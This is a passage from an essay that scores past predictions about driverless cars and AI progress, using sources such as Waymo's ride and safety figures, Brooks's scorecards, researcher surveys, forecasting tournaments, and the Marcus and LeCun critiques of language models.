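In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and by his count none had come true, even late. Most of the executives assumed that a car that could handle ordinary traffic would soon learn to handle everything else, so their misses are largely the result of the same mistake.

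Brooks describes a delivery truck on his street in San Francisco unloading a long pallet that stuck out past its side. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze through the gap, and Brooks stood in its way each time. He thinks a human driver would have realised that the truck was not going to move, and turned round. Any one situation like this is rare, but a car that drives all day in a city will meet many of them, and they hardly ever come up in a demonstration.

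### Paid driverless rides in late 2026

Waymo now runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its weekly rides as 10,000 in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. The article suggested that Waymo would reach a million a week by early 2026 if this continued. Waymo reported more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, and in November a spokesperson still said "over half a million". Extrapolation, which had underestimated the growth of AI training, overestimated Waymo's growth, probably because adding rides requires vehicles, depots and permits. Waymo's own target of a million a week by the end of 2026 now looks out of reach.

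By late October the service covered 15 cities, and recall filings in November listed 4,488 vehicles. Uber's customers took more than 30 million trips a day worldwide in 2025. Waymo's half a million trips a week come to about 70,000 a day, or roughly 0.2% of Uber's total.

The safety record is very good. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, or about 185 instead of about 1,025. The figures are Waymo's own, but outside researchers have reviewed earlier versions, and the gap is too large for small errors in the comparison to explain.

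They are a poorer guide to deaths and to unfamiliar roads. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so only about three would normally be expected in 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo says it compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which leaves out freeways. That omission matters because California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, after its cars had entered construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the regulator called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety and that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city.

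The service also still needs people. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Brooks reported a common belief that remote workers step in every few miles. California's data suggest that they step in less often, at least for serious problems. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. That total may exclude questions that a worker answers while the car keeps moving. Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles had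 no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Empty miles and on-call staff make the savings smaller than early forecasts assumed when they only subtracted the driver's wages.

### Demonstration, reliability and wide use

Much of the confusion about both forecasts comes from treating three dates as one.

| | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that read scans | 2017, for one disease on chest X-rays | Early 2020s for some single tasks; not yet for scans in general | Common as an aid; almost nowhere as a replacement |
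| Cars that drive themselves | 1987 with people on board; 2017 with nobody on board | About 2023 to 2025, in mapped parts of some cities | Not yet |

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team demonstrated a van that drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Waymo's first unoccupied cars appeared on public roads near Phoenix thirty years later. In February 2023 Waymo reported its first million miles without a driver, with two collisions serious enough for a police report, and a study of 56 million miles followed in 2025. The date when driverless cars became reliable is less exact than the dates of the first demonstration and the first unoccupied cars, because it depends on how many miles one wants to see and on which roads.

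Tools sometimes come into wide use before they work. By about 2010, American clinics were using an older kind of software on most mammograms, partly because insurers paid extra for it. A large study in 2015 found that it had not made radiologists any more accurate. How widely a tool is used therefore doesn't prove whether it works, so robotaxis may work even though there are few of them.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people regularly confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. He thinks even software usually takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies reshape an economy only after about fifty years of large-scale use. These timescales fit cars and hospitals well, but they fit language models less well because people could use them on phones and computers they already owned.

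### Scoring the sceptics

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of his dates took the form "no earlier than". He argued that, besides getting cars to drive themselves, companies had to work out how the cars would pick people up, deal with police officers and make a profit, and that cities would have to adapt.

| Brooks's forecast for US cities | No earlier than | What happened | Result |
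|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in late 2020, and paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022 | About right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in early 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 | Probably about eight years too late |
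| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 | Undecided |

(The first date is 2022 in a copy of the original post and 2021 in the later scorecards.)

Brooks also put no-earlier-than dates on special freeway lanes for driverless cars, driverless delivery vans and garages where cars park themselves. He was right about all of these, but a forecast of this kind is wrong only if something arrives early. Someone who had answered "not before 2050" to every question would have done just as well on them. His dates are more impressive next to those of the executives, who answered similar questions at the same time. They expected driverless taxis at scale by about 2020, and he was much closer.

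The forecast for 2032 is the hardest to score. Brooks admits that Waymo's service looks and feels like what he described, but he does not count it, because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. In mid-2026, however, he relaxed his definition in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and let services with remote help count towards the fifty cities. If the same rule applies to the 2032 forecast, his only remaining objection is where the cars stop. That objection is partly reasonable, since he wrote in 2018 that the service should do what Uber does. But few passengers would think that stopping round the corner makes a taxi a different technology, so the forecast looks wrong and, unlike the executives' forecasts, too pessimistic.

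Other sceptics did worse. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described people who had doubted robotaxis as "ultimately validated", because the authorities had ordered the cars off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Waymo kept its permits, and its weekly rides grew about fiftyfold between May 2023 and March 2026.

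Brooks has already marked his 50-city forecast as correct, eighteen months early. He reasoned that Waymo would have 10 cities by the end of 2026 and could not grow fivefold in a year. It had 15 by October, so it needs to grow 3.3-fold to reach 50. If it keeps adding one city a month, its pace in the first ten months of 2026, it will have 29 at the end of 2027. If it keeps tripling every ten months, it will have about 70. The slower path is more likely, given the trouble on freeways and the need for new vehicles, but Brooks should wait until the end of 2027 to score his forecast.

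His forecast may also need a clearer definition of a city. In September 2026, Compton (2026) put Waymo's total at 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, while Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo's Phoenix service also covers parts of Mesa and Chandler, both among the hundred biggest cities in the country, so a literal reading of the forecast would count that service several times.

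## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments

Hinton, Musk and Brooks made their predictions as individuals, and people remember them partly because they were bold. In a survey, many people answer the same question, including those who would never have volunteered a prediction. In a forecasting tournament, organizers also score the answers. AI researchers and professional forecasters have taken part in several of both since 2016, and enough of the questions have been resolved to assess how accurate their answers were.

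### Four surveys by AI Impacts

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys, it invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two best-known machine learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded to six publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid people to take part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting those with strong views about AI's dangers.

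The table shows the dates by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every *task*, and of full automation, which covers every *occupation*.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the last two columns is the largest sign that wording affects the answers, but a much smaller change in wording also matters. AI Impacts asks some respondents when the chance of HLMI will reach 50%, and others how likely HLMI is within a given number of years. In 2016 the median answer to the first question was 40 years. Respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%, when consistent answers would have been 50%. The date of 2061 combines both versions. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016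 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) gives 2056, which matches the first version alone.

Most respondents specialize in some part of AI, and few have studied its future. In 2023, only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part in such surveys. AI Impacts found a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier. With a full response, the forecast date might have been slightly earlier.

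The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The wider pool of respondents may explain part of the change. But if most of it was a reaction to language models, the 2022 respondents had underestimated progress that was only months away.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026, by which time progress in AI had made some of the answers out of date. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates had moved earlier again.

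### The milestones of 2016

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet. But the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. In early 2023 Levermore judged that ten had happened, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their timing was about right on average, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or had divided every waiting time by 1.5 (0.26).

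The score is less impressive as evidence that they knew *which* milestones would come first. Suppose that someone had known only that ten of the 32 would happen, and had given every one of them the same 31% chance. That person would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32} \times \frac{22}{32} \approx 0.21,$$

which is nearly as good. In fairness, nobody knew the total in 2016, and Levermore's method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, which probably cost them a little. By his assessment, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

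In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same list differently, comparing the year each milestone happened with the year by which researchers had given it a 50% chance. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. AI still couldn't win at Angry Birds, which was the only result outside the range they were 90% sure of. Alexander at first found this accuracy "mind-boggling", but changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey.

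That survey repeated the questions in the same words. Nine of the milestones happened earlier than the new respondents expected, and none happened later. Eight of the nine happened before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Some had happened before anyone answered the survey. A program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

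Alexander suspects that respondents may have picked a waiting time that sounded right for the difficulty of the task instead of really forecasting: about three years for a task that seemed easy, five to ten for one that seemed moderately hard, and about fifty for one that seemed very hard. They would then give the same waiting time whenever they were asked. The 2016 respondents would have looked prescient because AI happened to master the moderately hard tasks about six years later, and the same habit would have made the 2022 respondents look foolish. He connects this with "Platt's Law", the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away.

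If everyone had reasoned like this, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median date moved three years later, so the explanation is perhaps half right. It doesn't fit HLMI, whose date moved by only one year. It fits the mathematics questions even less, because there researchers had noticed that something was changing and gave earlier dates. In 2016 they gave 2066 as the date by which AI would have an even chance of proving new theorems good enough for top journals, and in 2022 they gave 2037. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian university students, moved from 2051 to 2027.

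### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters have a proven record on political and economic questions, which raised the question of whether they would also predict AI better than people who work on it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some extending to 2100, and worked in teams where they tried to change one another's minds. The organisers wanted to know whether argument would bring the two groups closer, and whether people who made accurate short-term forecasts held different long-term views.

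By 2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the eventual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

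| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but the specialists had given each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they depended on nothing else, they would amount to one question, and the specialists' advantage would be a factor of about three. The actual factor is somewhere in between. Both groups did poorly on the Olympiad question, with Brier scores of 0.84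 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score.

The superforecasters' caution served them better on green technology. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, but the specialists overestimated it by more. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who expect less change than enthusiasts do will usually be right about new technology, but language models were an exception.

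The typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is limited evidence about AI, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

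Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks, so the results can't show which of those views is right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists put it at 9%.

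### Metaculus and the AI Digest survey

The forecasting site Metaculus has a longer record. It combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander describes an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often something has happened so far. If an event occurred in $s$ of the past $n$ periods, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next one at

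$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Under one simple rule, an event that hasn't happened in the past eight years has a 10% chance of happening next year. Metaculus beat the rule easily on questions in general, and its margin on questions about AI was about 70% as large. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, but Metaculus may also have asked harder questions about it.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports predictions that 421 people made between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents followed AI much more closely than most people. The research group Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reports that most of them came to the survey through social media and a newsletter. They were far from typical even of AI researchers, since half expected HLMI by 2030 and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to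 something as bad as human extinction.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
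| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. This is a good record for a year in which most of the scores at least doubled. Much of the success on FrontierMath was luck, though, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the question was due. People who answered later could start from 24%, and their forecasts raised the median to 40%.

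The respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, but they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

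They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many of them had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new weapon, and paid too little attention to the other way a model could meet the criterion for a high rating, by giving real help to people with only basic training.

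### Olympiad gold and the wager

Forecasters had the most reason to trust their long-range predictions about AI in mathematics, because the problems are well defined, the standard for success doesn't change, and experts know roughly how hard each problem is.

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued at length about whether AI would improve steadily or in sudden jumps. They found it hard to name any near-term event on which they disagreed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 Christiano recorded that he gave AI an 8% chance of being able to win gold by the end of 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

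Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence of who was right in the larger argument. Both had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had considered it twice as probable as the other did, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one. Even those odds may favour him too much on whether progress comes in jumps, because Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, and reaching it from there did not require a jump.

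Christiano's 8% was also close to the 8.6% that the tournament's specialists gave the same year. People who had thought hard about AI evidently agreed that gold by 2025 was unlikely, and the superforecasters gave it almost no chance.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize problems. By 2024 mathematicians had solved one. Forecasters began to use the problems to test whether AI could do original mathematics at the highest level.

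The Forecasting Research Institute put a question about them to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it set up in 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people from the industry, who answer monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The experts disagreed widely, with at least a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. For 2040, Sarma and colleagues report that the top quarter put the chance at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less.

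The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 were even more pessimistic. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem at this level in about 2054.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the six problems still unsolved on the Clay Institute's list. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever or can break down. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list, was found with AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

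| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems of the standard of top journals | AI researchers, 2016 | 50% by 2066 | Done by 2026 |
| The same | AI researchers, 2022 | 50% by 2037 | Done by 2026 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | July 2025 |
| The same | Tournament specialists, 2022 | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| The same | Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | 8% and at least 16% | July 2025 |
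| A problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | Expert panel, 2025 | Median of 20% | September 2026 |

The researchers of 2024 expected to wait thirty years, exactly as in Platt's Law, and waited less than two. Their date is also close to what Laplace's rule would have given them. Under that rule, if something hasn't happened in $n$ years, the chance that it still won't have happened after another $m$ years is

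$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

No AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in the 25 years from 2000 to 2024. With $n = 25$, the chance that none will solve one in the next $m$ years falls to one half when $m = 26$, which gives 2050. The researchers may not have done this calculation, but their median date was no better than the guess of someone who knew nothing about AI except that it hadn't solved one of these problems yet.

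A 20% forecast is different, because events with a 20% chance often happen. The panel's median gets a Brier score of 0.64, which is poor but not absurd, and the quarter of experts who said 50% or more did respectably. Few people forecast how fast it would happen. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

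The panel also underestimated progress on other technical questions. Most members expected AI to score less than a third on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. By Todd's account, AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one season's problems soon after the survey closed.

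In spring 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. All three groups gave medians of between three and three and a half hours. The measured figure was one and a half hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but Todd writes that AI had already reached three hours that month. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements on 8 May, while people were still filling in the survey, so most respondents used an out-of-date figure.

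The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In 2022 they were much more sceptical about AI than the specialists, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to be able to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the panel's experts did.

### Why they were too slow

General pessimism can't explain these underestimates, because the same tournament participants expected too much of green technology and the AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Skepticism about AI isn't the full explanation either, since people who expected HLMI by 2030 still forecast only half of the actual revenue.

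Forecasters go wrong partly because they misjudge how benchmark scores rise. Todd, who sits on the expert panel, admits he had not fully grasped that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds of a right answer double every six months. A benchmark that starts at 2% reaches about 4% after six months. Someone who draws a straight line through those two points expects 10% after two years and 14% after three. But after two years the odds have doubled four times, from 2:98 to 32:98, which gives a score of about 25%. After three years the score is about 57%. Forecasters who make this mistake will keep underestimating scores until the benchmark is nearly full and the curve flattens.

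Another reason is that the habits that make superforecasters good at politics can mislead them about AI. Dramatic political events are rare, so the safest starting assumption is usually that next year will look like this one. That assumption gave them an advantage on carbon capture. But large changes on AI benchmarks had become normal by 2022, so it made more sense to start from the rate of change than from the current level.

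Many forecasters also had old information. The 2022 respondents who expected AI to master poker in 2027 either didn't know about Pluribus or didn't think of it. The field moves so fast that someone a year behind can be wrong about what already exists.

Todd also misjudged what makes a mathematical task hard. For AI, the gap between answering very difficult questions that somebody has already solved and finding something new turned out to be small. Todd expected a larger one, which was reasonable because most people who do brilliantly in exams never prove an important theorem. One likely reason the gap was small is that a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. A system can therefore attempt millions of problems, learn from the attempts that succeed, and discard its own bad ideas without waiting for a person to judge them. Few other kinds of original work allow this, so forecasters who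 now expect equally fast progress in history or management could be overestimating it.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

It is tempting to conclude that researchers who were 28 years too late about mathematics must also be far too late about HLMI, which the 2023 respondents put at 2047. The conclusion doesn't follow, because HLMI requires machines to do *every* task. If $T_i$ is the date at which AI can do task $i$ better and more cheaply than people, then

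$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max_i T_i.$$

The date of HLMI depends on the last task AI learns to do. If that task is something like plumbing in old houses, and progress there continues as before, HLMI would come no sooner even if AI could prove every theorem tomorrow. Levermore scored the 2016 milestones and found that robotics was one of the areas where researchers had been too optimistic. Driverless cars took thirty years to get from a demonstration to driving with nobody in the driver's seat.

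The errors are still relevant if they have a common cause. Researchers who underestimate how fast learning systems improve in general will probably also predict dates that are too late for physical tasks. And AI that can do original mathematics may speed up research on robots and on AI itself, in which case the dates on the right-hand side of the formula would move earlier. Both are good reasons to move the HLMI date earlier, but neither establishes by how much, and it would be a coincidence if the correct shift were the same 28 years.

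The scored forecasts offer little help in judging predictions about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. If expecting HLMI soon came from a better understanding of AI, the first group should have been more accurate. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how closely the benchmarks relate to ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and had a median for AGI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI will take several decades.

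The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the outcome will be the one they thought more likely, but the AI Digest forecasters, whose median was 2030, also thought it more likely.

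## Predictions that language models would stall

Some people expected AGI to take decades because they thought companies were building the wrong kind of machine. The best known are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta until late 2025; and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles. None of them thought AI was impossible. Like Dreyfus in 1965, they pointed to things that existing programs did badly and concluded that the approach had a limit.

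Their objections depend on how language models work. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. LeCun (2024) estimated in *Objective-Driven AI* that the training text comes to about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats, which is why researchers call it autoregressive. After this initial training, developers train the model further to give answers that people prefer. Since about 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Models trained this way write out long workings before they answer.

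### Marcus's wall and his wagers

In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", under which language models predicted text better as they grew. Marcus objected that predicting text is not the same as understanding it, and that the laws might stop holding. He wrote that the field might already be running into limits, because larger models had improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As one example, he described how he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

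The essay had no deadline and its main claim was hedged, so nobody can score it strictly. In one sense, diminishing returns were part of the scaling laws from the start. In Kaplan's results, a model's prediction error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Cutting the error by 10% therefore took

$$0.9^{-1/0.05} = 0.9^{-20} \approx 8$$

times as much computing. What mattered was whether such small reductions would bring useful new abilities, and they did. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better at the everyday reasoning that Marcus had tested. As a forecast of the next few years, the essay's title was wrong.

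Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Much of it was, and that claim is still open. But the essay also suggested that progress was already slowing, and readers who believed this would have been surprised by the progress made in 2023.

His clearest miss, which Todd recounts, was dismissing Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast as "pure fantasy". Most experts also doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem so soon, but the expert panel's median forecast of 20% scores much better than "fantasy". If "fantasy" meant a 2% chance, its Brier score is 0.96, against 0.64 for the panel's median.

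Marcus deserves credit for offering to bet on his views. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 wager. He and Davis listed five tasks, and Musk would win if AI could do three of them by the end of 2029:

- follow a film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
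- turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

Musk never accepted the bet. By late 2026 he would have had a good chance of winning, since AI systems already write long computer-checked proofs and do well with books and films. They are still far from being able to cook in a kitchen.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a similar bet in December 2024. It covers ten tasks, including legal briefs without invented cases, books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and discoveries worthy of a Nobel. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above $20/22$, or 91%, so the bet doesn't imply that each man thought the odds were even. The bet is still open, and the literary tasks could take a while to judge.

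Marcus also makes yearly predictions, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The first two on his new list were that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that home robots would remain mostly demonstrations. Both look safe for 2026, but they were easy to get right, like Brooks's no-earlier-than dates. Marcus himself doubted that many people would disagree with the one about AGI.

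### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun offered a mathematical reason for thinking that language models were "doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. In his 2024 slides, LeCun wrote that this accumulation of errors was not fixable "without a major redesign".

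The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and locates the problem in those two assumptions. A person who makes a slip in a calculation can notice it three lines later and go back. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. Over a long answer, the chance that it is on the right track settles at

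$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

If $e$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 0.02, this is 95%, however long the answer gets. A program that can identify correct answers helps too. If a single attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time.

Even if a model never recovers from an error, the formula allows a lot of progress. The output length at which a model is right half the time is about $0.69/e$, so cutting the error rate $e$ tenfold multiplies that length by ten. In posts copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that reducing $e$ through training would only mitigate the problem and that a real solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive.

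The evidence went against LeCun within months. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose as it wrote longer workings, even though it still produced one token after another. LeCun had also objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computing between question and answer, but the amount is fixed only for each token. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working does about a thousand times as much computing as one that answers in a single token.

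LeCun also wrote in his slides that language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators and search engines. That was fair in March 2024. Sixteen months later, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they now use tools routinely.

He also argued from the amount of data a child takes in. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models had read. In January 2025, in the World Economic Forum session *Debating Technology*, he said the two amounts were about equal. The models' training sets had grown, and he had lowered his estimate of what each fibre in the optic nerve carries from ten bytes a second to one. He still concluded that text alone would never be enough. That may be right, because sight could teach things that text can't, but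 the comparison of volumes no longer supports it.

### A five-year deadline that moved

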